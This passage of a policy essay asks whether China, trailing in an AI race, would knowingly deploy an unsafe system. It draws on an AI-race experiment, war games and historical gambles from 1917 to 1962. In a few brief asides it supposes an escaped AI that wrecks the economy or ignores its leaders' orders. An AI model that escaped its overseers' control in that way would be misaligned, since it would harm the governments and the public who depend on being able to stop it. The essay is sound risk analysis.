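The idea also fits a shared disaster less well than a lost war. A ruler who loses a war badly may still escape into exile, which would offer no safety from an AI that ruined the whole world. If losing control of the AI meant death for the ruler and the ruler's family, failure would be far worse than defeat, and the motive to gamble would mostly disappear. It would remain if the ruler expected something milder, such as a wrecked economy, or if losing power at home was likely to be fatal anyway.

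### An experimental AI race

Researchers have only recently tested whether falling behind leads people to take risks in something resembling an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played a company competing with one other player to develop a technology.

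In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round, whatever the opponent did. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players never knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

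Each unsafe move raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A player who chose the unsafe option in every round faced the maximum risk, and one who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk. Players could see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its behaviour differed from that of the other two groups, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According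 to one caption, there was more unsafe play at the higher risks, but according to the main regression there was less. The regression is more likely to be right, since it agrees with the other statistics and with the researchers' model.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player's own last move had been safe, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were just over 80% higher if the opponent's last move had been unsafe.

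The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant at the 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally registered, the effects of the opponent's move and of position both narrowly missed significance.

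The simpler versions may understate the effect of falling behind. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so people who prefer them will tend to be in the lead. Because players earned their positions instead of being assigned them at random, the experiment cannot separate this tendency from any effect of position. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their results do not establish causation.

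They also built a model of a population in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When risk was low, the model favoured players who always chose the unsafe option. At intermediate risk, it favoured those who opened with an unsafe move and then copied their opponent, and at high risk, those who opened with a safe move and then copied. The model matched the broad pattern of the data, but the best fit required a lot of random behaviour.

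Unsafe play in this game was also often good strategy. In a nine-round game against someone who always played safe, one unsafe move was enough to win. Even in the most dangerous group, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so it gave a 90% chance of keeping the whole prize instead of a guaranteed half. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could choose the unsafe option for the rest of the game at no risk. That rule might partly explain any tendency to take risks when behind.

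Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had chosen the unsafe moves. If a disaster would hurt both players, each would have reason to fear the other's risks as well as their own. That might encourage both to hold back, or it might make a player hurry to win before a careless opponent caused one. The experiment tested neither possibility, and its participants risked only their earnings from a short online game.

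### Athletes and fund managers

Weightlifting provides a cleaner test of how rank affects risk. Lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight earns a better score but is more likely to end in failure, so researchers can see how much risk each athlete meant to take. In a 2012 paper, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero analysed years of international competitions and found that athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. Leaders and athletes far down the ranking took less risk.

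This fits Stafford and colleagues' race model better than the view that competitors take more risks the further they fall behind. But the lifters took ordinary risks. Each had three attempts at each type of lift, and a failure lost the athlete a chance at a medal.

The evidence from investment funds is more mixed. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported that American mutual funds doing badly by midyear tended to increase their risk in the second half more than successful funds did. When Jeffrey Busse re-examined the question in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns, the effect disappeared.

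Fernández Domingos and Han cite other contest experiments in which people took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. An AI race that was nearly over would have both features. In nearly all of this research, however, the worst outcome of a gamble is about the same as losing, so a competitor who is going to lose anyway gives up very little by gambling. Few of these studies show what competitors do when a failed gamble is much worse than defeat, which is the choice China would face.

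### What players do in simulation games

Simulation games come closer to the real situation but provide much weaker evidence. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions, held between 2020 and 2024, of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team allocates its research budget and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do.

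In the game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leading side from deploying transformative AI. These attacks fit the earlier prediction that a desperate trailing state would turn to sabotage before gambling on dangerous AI. But companies in the game often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, which could expose a government to a danger that none of its officials had chosen.

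These findings are the recollections of three senior facilitators, and "sometimes" could mean a few games or many. The game's creators also designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence both what players do and what facilitators remember. Players also face no real consequences for starting a war. But simulated crises do not always make people reckless. Reid Pauly examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

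*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes *Breakwater*, a game RAND developed about that rivalry. RAND uses it to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they will tolerate. RAND has so far offered only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Because the game is mainly about attacks on a rival, it is better suited to showing when a trailing state would turn to sabotage than whether it would release an AI it did not trust.

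An earlier set of RAND exercises suggests that beliefs about the race may matter as much as position in it. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, asked participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of human-level AI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Officials in Beijing who held the same belief might also be tempted to skip the reviews in which someone could object.

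## Governments that gambled from behind, and governments that did not

Germany in 1917, Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union in 1962 each took an enormous risk against stronger opponents. Surviving papers and memoirs show roughly what their leaders expected, and those expectations are a better guide to how Beijing might choose than the outcomes are. The comparison should also include governments that were behind but waited or gave ground.

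### Germany, January 1917

By the end of 1916 Germany's enemies had more people, money and raw materials, and a British blockade was keeping out food. The German navy wanted its submarines to sink every ship heading for Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. This would sink American ships and kill American passengers, so it would probably bring the United States into the war.

The chief of the naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), made the case in a memorandum to the army's commander. He calculated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He predicted that submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and scare away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would lose 39% of its sea trade, and he declared that it would have to sue for peace within those five months. Herwig (2000), in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*,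 describes this as a guarantee of success by "slide-rule calculations".

Holtzendorff wanted to start by 1 February, because poor harvests were forcing Britain to fetch grain from as far away as Australia. He thought this was probably Germany's last opportunity, and that the alternative was exhaustion on both sides. He took war with the United States seriously but expected it to make little difference, because the Americans would lack the ships to send many troops and would not fight on alone after Britain had made peace.

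*Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects memoirs and official findings showing that other officials saw the weaknesses in this plan. Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, stayed up the night before the decision to write a rebuttal. He pointed out that nobody could know what percentage would break Britain. If the Americans joined the war and ate 10% less grain, they would free enough to feed Britain for three months. Even if submarines sank half of it, Britain could still have more bread than before. Helfferich also saw no need to hurry, because British stocks would keep shrinking through the winter.

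The navy had been wrong before. In 1915 its leaders said Britain would give in after six weeks, and in 1916 they said six months. The Kaiser turned down an unrestricted campaign in March 1916 because Germany had too few submarines, and that August the army itself asked to wait.

By January 1917 Germany had more submarines and had beaten Romania, which had joined Germany's enemies the previous summer. Two national heroes, Field Marshal Hindenburg and General Ludendorff, now ran the army. They told the Kaiser that they could not take responsibility for the war on land unless the submarine campaign began by 1 February. They had already agreed to seek a new chancellor if Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg refused to cooperate. Bethmann told the Kaiser that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or fail, and that failure would mean "the worst end". But he said he could not advise the Kaiser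 to overrule the military.

Whether the campaign was worth trying depended largely on what Germany could expect if it waited. Suppose victory is worth 0 and total defeat −1, and the campaign must end in one or the other. If waiting means slow exhaustion worth −0.8, the campaign is worth trying with any chance of success above 20%. If waiting could bring a negotiated peace worth −0.3, the chance has to be above 70%.

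President Wilson was trying to arrange peace talks. Bethmann had encouraged this but no longer expected acceptable terms. A German parliamentary inquiry concluded in 1920 that the submarine decision had wrecked Wilson's effort. When Wilson renewed his offer in late January, some submarines had already sailed, and Bethmann heard that recalling them was technically impossible. The inquiry doubted this, but thought that nobody in the government had the power to stop the campaign by then.

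For several months, according to Gay, the submarines sank at least as many ships as the navy had promised. But Britain organised its merchant ships into convoys and fought on, and the United States entered the war in April. Holtzendorff had correctly predicted the sinkings but misjudged their effect. A government could make the same mistake with AI if its engineers correctly predicted what a system could do, but it wrongly assumed that this would make its rival give in.

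Bethmann had the most to lose personally by objecting, and he lost his office in July anyway. Mertz von Quirnheim, in *Erich Ludendorff vs Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg*, recalls how the two generals offered their resignations to force him out. The Kaiser lost his throne because of the defeat, but Hindenburg was still popular enough to win the presidency in 1925. None of these men expected Germany to be destroyed. The worst outcome they discussed was a crushing defeat, and several thought Germany was already heading for defeat.

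### Japan, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 it moved troops into the south of French Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to leave China.

Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* reports that Nagano doubted Japan could win in that time and advised reaching an agreement with the Americans. The head of the Planning Board, Suzuki (1941), was more pessimistic about the oil, saying in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* that the reserves would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilian use. Japanese planners also expected their navy to fall from 70% of American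 tonnage in 1941 to 30% in 1944.

By September Nagano wanted to fight if negotiations failed, but he did not promise victory. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) warned that Japan had no means of subjugating the enemy or breaking its will to fight. Even winning a major sea battle would not end the war, because the Americans would fall back on their stronger industry. Japan's only option was to seize oil and strategic islands quickly and then hold out. After that, Nagano thought, the outcome would depend mostly on Japan's total strength and on events elsewhere.

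Ministries and military staffs were just as frank in October, when they drew up *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941). They judged that Japan could not force the United States to submit and that Germany and Italy would be of little help. They thought waiting until March would benefit Japanese diplomacy but make an offensive impossible. They were too optimistic in expecting Germany to defeat the Soviet Union, whose counter-attack outside Moscow began two days before Japan bombed Pearl Harbor.

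Japan had officers who could do this kind of analysis. Smethurst notes in *Planning for War* (2020) that the army trained its elite staff officers to compare Japan's economy and logistics with those of possible enemies. But the navy had started late, and in March 1941 its staff had completed only "an extremely rough study" of how to fight the United States and Britain, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*.

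Japan also had no definite plan for ending the war. Hideki Tojo, in *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, recalled saying so to a meeting of former prime ministers on 29 November. The government had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate. Two of the former prime ministers, both admirals, wanted to avoid war even if the talks with Washington failed. Another view at the meeting was that Japan should fight for its existence even if it foresaw defeat. Tojo was on trial for his life when he testified and wanted to show that Japan had no choice, but he had little reason to lie about lacking a plan to end the war.

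Japan's leaders were confident about the first few months of the war but vague about the rest, and they do not seem to have put a number on their chance of success. Morton finds no sign that they hoped to defeat the United States completely. They expected to take what they wanted and then negotiate, and many believed that Americans would not put up with a long and bloody war.

Waiting looked so bad partly because the army refused to consider the obvious alternative, leaving China. In October the prime minister, Prince Konoe, proposed giving in temporarily over China. Tojo, then war minister, refused. Konoe resigned and Tojo replaced him. Leaving China would have been humiliating, but it would have spared Japan's cities and probably let it keep Korea and Taiwan. On the scale used earlier, Tojo was acting as though enmity (*e*) were close to 1, which makes almost any gamble look worthwhile.

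Backing down could also have endangered Japan's leaders personally. Military officers had murdered several politicians in the 1930s, and Emperor Hirohito said after the war that vetoing the decision to go to war would have led to a coup. Gambling for resurrection may therefore explain part of the decision.

Japan's government came closest of the three to knowingly accepting national ruin. Some of its leaders thought defeat likely and preferred it to submission. But in 1941, before anyone had an atomic bomb, defeat meant losing an empire and perhaps being occupied, not extinction.

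### The Soviet Union, 1962

In October 1961 a senior American official announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America. The Americans had several times as many that could reach the Soviet Union, as well as missile submarines and a much larger bomber force. But the Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could hit much of the United States from Cuba.

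In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, persuaded his colleagues to send missiles to Cuba secretly. The planned 40 launchers would have at least nearly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could reach America. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba's communist government, which American-backed exiles had tried to overthrow the year before. Historians still disagree about which aim mattered more.

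Khrushchev thought the plan would probably work. He meant to reveal the missiles in November, once they were ready, and expected President Kennedy to tolerate them as Moscow tolerated American missiles in Turkey. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan doubted that the missiles would stay secret. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, later recalled warning of an explosion of anger in the United States. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

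Kennedy afterwards put the chance that the crisis would end in war at "1 in 3 to even". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) quotes this estimate in arguing against an AI race. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, thought the chance of nuclear war was about one in ten. These American guesses about the crisis itself show how dangerous Khrushchev's decision turned out to be, but not how much danger he accepted in May.

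Khrushchev's retreat is better evidence of his attitude to risk. Within days of Kennedy's public demand, he had turned back most of the ships bound for Cuba and told his colleagues he was ready to remove the missiles. He announced on 28 October that he would remove them.

Suppose Khrushchev had believed that holding firm carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and would otherwise succeed. By the simple rule, holding firm would have been worth it only if *e* was above one-third, meaning retreat was more than a third as bad as nuclear war. At Nitze's odds, the threshold would have been one-tenth. Khrushchev retreated, so he presumably thought *e* was below his own estimate of the chance of war. But the Americans also made retreat easier by promising not to invade Cuba and secretly promising to remove their missiles from Turkey.

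Waiting would not have ruined the Soviet Union, which caught up with the United States in long-range missiles around 1970. Khrushchev's position was fairly safe in 1962, so he was not desperate to save his job. He chose humiliation in Cuba over a greater risk of war, and that failure helped his colleagues remove him two years later.

The crisis also created dangers that neither leader had chosen. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and the American crews trying to force them to the surface did not know this. By some accounts, one captain wanted to fire. Khrushchev could still end the crisis because almost all of his forces obeyed him, whereas an escaped AI would not obey a leader's orders.

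Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the superpowers later turned to arms control and argues that the United States and China should now do the same for AI. Arms control became possible in the 1960s only after a near-disaster, and there is no guarantee that the United States and China would get a similar warning about AI and both survive it.

### China in Korea, 1950

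China's entry into the Korean War is the case least consistent with the view that China is cautious. In October 1950, American forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. The People's Republic was one year old and had no atomic bomb and hardly any air force, while the United States had about 300 atomic bombs. Most of Mao Zedong's senior colleagues had doubts about entering the war. Stalin then said that Soviet aircraft would not be ready to protect the Chinese troops, but Mao sent the troops anyway.

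Mao knew that the Americans might retaliate against China itself. In a telegram he drafted to Stalin in early October, he wrote that China had to be prepared for them to bomb its cities and industry. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese forces, argued that if the war devastated the country, it would be as though the civil war had lasted a few years longer. China's official count of its dead is more than 180,000, and many foreign estimates are much higher.

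China's communist government knowingly fought a much stronger nuclear power in Korea. Mao did so because he thought an American army on the border would be a permanent threat and would encourage the party's enemies at home, not because he sought supremacy over the United States. He also had reasons to think China would survive. Most Chinese people lived in the countryside, the bombs of 1950 were far less powerful than later ones, and China had signed an alliance with the Soviet Union that February. Mao called the troops volunteers, which gave Washington an excuse to keep the war inside Korea.

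Mao probably thought China had a good chance of stopping the Americans and faced a real risk of terrible but survivable damage. It is easy to imagine Chinese leaders making a similar calculation about AI if they expected an escaped system to wreck the economy without destroying the country, but much harder if they believed it might kill everyone.

### Governments that waited or gave way

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Stalin did not respond with a desperate attack, although he had the largest army in Europe and the Americans had only nine bombs in 1946. He ordered a crash programme, used spies to copy the American design and tested a bomb in August 1949. Meanwhile, he challenged the Western powers but then backed down. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 under Western pressure, and when he blockaded West Berlin in 1948 he did not shoot down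 the aircraft supplying the city.

Stalin could be patient because he expected to catch up. A monopoly on a few slowly built bombs was unlikely to make the Soviet Union powerless within months. His choice supports the earlier conclusion that a trailing state has little reason to gamble while copying and stealing still work. It is weaker evidence about a race in which the leading state's advantage grows every week.

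The Soviet leaders of the 1980s could not expect to catch up so easily, and computers were one of the main reasons. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers, which the Soviet Union did not dare to make widely available. Ogarkov thought the Soviet Union could never match American weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that would require a political revolution too.

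Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, tried reform. He agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles in 1987, announced a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988 and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. A year later he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, but they were trying to hold the Soviet Union together, not to attack the West, and they gave up after three days.

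Gorbachev thought reform would revive the Soviet Union, not end it, and by the time he was clearly wrong he had little power left. He could also give up territory without fearing invasion, because the country had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Even so, the Soviet Union lost a technological race, lost its allies and then broke up without using its weapons to stop any of it, which is strong evidence against the idea that great powers will risk everything to avoid decline.

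China was far behind the United States from the 1980s to the 2000s and was more patient still. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping announced that the army would shrink by a million men. For years China kept only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, which had thousands of warheads. In 1996 the Americans sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and in 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. Beijing protested and spent more on its armed forces, but it did not gamble on a quick way to catch up.

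This record is closer to today's China than the others are, because the same party is still in power. But patience was easy then because the economy was growing by about 10% a year, so China could expect to be much stronger after another decade of peace. Its leaders have not yet had to decide whether to gamble while believing that their chance was about to disappear.

### What these cases can show

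This history gives only limited support to CNAS's claim that countries slightly behind take the greatest risks. The Soviet Union trailed the United States for most of the Cold War and took only a handful of risks comparable to placing missiles in Cuba. Germany rejected unrestricted submarine warfare in 1916 before adopting it in 1917. Leaders who gambled usually thought they would lose a great deal by waiting, while those who held back usually did not. Cuba fits this pattern least well, since the Soviet Union had time to catch up.

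A search for reckless governments turns up disasters, because failed wars are documented far more thoroughly than decisions not to fight, which may leave only a few pages of minutes. Hindsight also affects which decisions people call reckless. Britain's choice to fight on alone in 1940 was a long shot too, but people remember it as courage because it worked. These seven decisions therefore cannot be used to estimate how often trailing states gamble, but they are useful for showing how a government comes to do so.

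Several of the leaders who gambled did so more because they misjudged the odds than because they enjoyed risk. Holtzendorff wrote of "absolute certainty of success", and Khrushchev thought he could hide dozens of missiles from American spy planes. Better information should help if this is the usual problem, but Germany's leaders had it from Helfferich and did not want to hear it. The German generals already thought they needed the submarine campaign, which probably made the navy's figures easier to believe. A Chinese leadership that had decided it must not lose might be just as ready to believe an engineer who said an AI system was safe.

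No government is clearly known to have accepted a large risk of its own annihilation for a chance at supremacy. The atomic bomb test of 1945 was no exception, because calculations had put the risk of igniting the atmosphere close to zero. Fidel Castro probably came closest. During the missile crisis he urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba, and he said in 1992 that he had expected this to destroy his country. But Castro was responding to the threat of conquest, not seeking supremacy, and the decision belonged to Khrushchev, who was horrified by the proposal.

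This absence is some comfort, but governments have rarely had the chance to make such a gamble. Before nuclear weapons, very few choices could have destroyed a great power completely, and only a few states have had large nuclear arsenals since. Suppose governments have had ten real opportunities and turned down every one. Even if the opportunities were alike and independent, that record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with governments taking the gamble up to 26% of the time.

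## Dangerous technologies that states used before they were safe

Besides starting wars, governments have taken risks with technologies they developed, including bombs, germ weapons and reactors. The people in charge sometimes accepted a danger they knew about, but in other cases nobody had told them of it.

### Whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met a handful of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion could ignite the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough energy to fuse the nuclei around them, and the hydrogen in seawater might do the same. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there.

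Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, recalled in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he checked and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski then did fuller calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. In 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report.

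A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that two fusing nitrogen nuclei can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, but that much of this energy passes to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared gains and losses at different temperatures and found that the losses were always larger, even under pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses.

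At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's estimate that a dangerous bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. The bomb in the 1945 Trinity test was about a metre and a half across.

The calculation still had a weakness, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure this, and the results were even more reassuring than the theory. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely", according to Time. By the 1970s he was calling it "simply impossible".

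Bethe was right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the scientists got other things wrong. In 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and later found that this was very difficult. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected the Trinity test to yield about 1 kiloton and watched from a mound five miles away. The test yielded 18.6 kilotons. Given such errors, a careful outsider in 1945 might reasonably have put the chance of a mistake in the argument against atmospheric ignition well above the three in a million that Compton supposedly allowed.

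That limit is doubtful. It comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Compton. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood and that there had never been any such probability. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. But Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that Compton apparently never corrected the article. Kent infers that Compton probably did regard three in a million as about the most he could accept, though no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure.

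If Kent is right, Compton's enmity was tiny. Suppose he thought the bomb would raise the Allies' chance of winning the war by ten percentage points. By the earlier rule, d/(w − p) < e/(1 − e), he must have considered the end of mankind about 33,000 times as bad as losing to Hitler. Someone who only counted lives would have accepted far more risk. With 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died in the war on an average day.

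Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany was ahead, but they had their colleagues check whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere while work on it continued. The answer was reassuring, so they didn't have to choose between speed and safety. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so Los Alamos was no longer racing it. The episode shows that people who feared being behind could still examine a risk of global ruin, but not what they would have done in 1943 if Bethe had told them the risk was 5%.

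It is also unclear who would have decided. There seems to be no surviving record that anyone told Roosevelt or Truman about the problem, though Hitler did hear of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of turning the earth into a star. But Germany gave up on the bomb mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time.

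### Soviet germs

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. It was trying to catch up with the West. Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that the country had fallen far behind in genetics, and many officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who later moved to the United States, estimated that it employed about 60,000 people at its height.

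One Soviet anthrax plant was in a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people. In the spring of 1979, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a nearby ceramics factory and beyond. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* cites 77 confirmed inhalation cases and 68 deaths, and adds that the leak may have contained only a few milligrams of spores.

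The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The workers on the next shift did not know that the filter was missing, and the city's doctors did not know what they were treating. But the men who ran the programme knew that they were making anthrax by the tonne inside a city. After the leak they also knew how deadly a few milligrams could be, so they were clearly accepting the risk when they moved production to a remote site in Kazakhstan and made more.

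Soviet officials could expect an anthrax accident to stay local, because the disease hardly ever passes from one person to another. Their biological weapons programme also worked on smallpox, which does spread between people. Some researchers blame a field test for a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk that killed three people. Stockpiling smallpox is probably the closest any government has come to keeping a weapon that could spread out of control and infect its own people. But Soviet officials had a vaccine, and Soviet doctors ended the Aralsk outbreak with vaccination and quarantine. A government might have no comparable remedy for an escaped AI.

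### The reactor at Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl were RBMKs, a cheap design that grew out of reactors that made plutonium for bombs. The RBMK did not need the huge steel pressure vessels that Soviet factories struggled to produce. It also lacked the strong containment building that was usual in the West.

The RBMK had two dangerous flaws. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, which boiled more water. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, had graphite sections that could briefly speed it up as the rods went in. On 26 April 1986 the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods and switched off several safety systems for a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

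The designers had been warned. An RBMK near Leningrad had a serious accident in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the problem with the rods. The design institute wrote to other plants about the problem and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986. The operators at Chernobyl did not understand that the shutdown button could be dangerous, and the country's leaders knew even less. At a meeting in July 1986, Gorbachev complained that scientists and ministers had been telling the leadership for thirty years that everything was safe.

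Chernobyl was therefore mostly the result of negligence, and better information might have prevented it. Keeping the remaining RBMK reactors running afterwards was closer to an informed choice. Engineers modified them, and the authorities continued to use them because they needed the electricity. Chernobyl's last reactor did not close until 2000.

### A system for retaliating after the leaders were dead

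In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, before they could order retaliation. They responded by building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which went into service in 1985. Russian officials have revealed little about it, so most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers.

By their accounts, Perimeter did nothing until leaders switched it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions. If the system detected an attack and lost contact with the high command, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting the order to fire the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it.

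The leaders who approved Perimeter understood its risk. A false alarm combined with a communications failure could have left a few junior officers to decide whether to start a nuclear war. But the system also let the leaders wait when a warning was doubtful, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation, and it may even have made an accidental war less likely. Perimeter is modest evidence that a frightened government will delegate a great deal to machines and still keep the last step for people. However, nuclear missiles take minutes to arrive, which leaves officers some time to think. An AI race might reward a government for removing people from much faster decisions.

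### Why China might be accident-prone

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS see the Soviet pattern in China. Their *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) argues that China suffers from "disaster amnesia", in which censors hide accidents and the public therefore doesn't demand safer technology. They say officials also suppress bad news to protect their careers, which lets small problems grow into large ones. Kelley added in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers have essentially no protection and rarely reach the public.

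Chinese authorities have repeatedly concealed disasters. In the 1990s local officials hid for years that people were catching HIV by selling blood or receiving transfusions, and at least a million were infected. The government hid the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on a system meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet in the winter of 2019–20 it took weeks to admit that COVID-19 spread between people, and by then seven million people had left Wuhan. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried some of the wreckage.

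Drexel and Kelley also blame haste. In 1996, when China was hurrying into the satellite-launch business, a rocket crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. Their most serious example is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise rapidly, which led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people between 1959 and 1961.

False harvest reports misled Mao, but he also heard direct criticism of the Great Leap Forward. In the summer of 1959 Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in Korea, told him the policy was failing. Mao dismissed Peng and pressed on, and the worst of the famine followed. During the COVID-19 outbreak, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the health commission privately warned provincial officials on 14 January 2020 that the situation was severe, six days before the public heard. Bad news therefore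 sometimes reaches the top in China without changing what the government does. For AI, this is more worrying than censorship alone, because advisers may stop giving honest warnings after a leader punishes someone for doing so.

Drexel and Kelley's list is weaker as a comparison between countries. Every large industrial country has terrible accidents, and Drexel and Kelley do not compare accident rates. They say public outrage over the Wenzhou train crash led to little lasting reform, but the government cut top train speeds and suspended new lines, and it has since built the world's largest high-speed network, which has had very few passenger deaths. They also point out that nearly four in five Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Kelley concedes in the interview that such optimism does not by itself make China more dangerous.

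Drexel went further in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), calling China's "deficient safety culture" probably the largest source of catastrophic AI risk, larger than any failure of diplomacy or of industry forums. He concluded that two nearly equal rivals would be dangerous because they would undercut each other's standards, and that spreading American AI may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. Most of his argument is about negligence, and little of it is about whether Beijing would knowingly gamble.

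### Where China has held back

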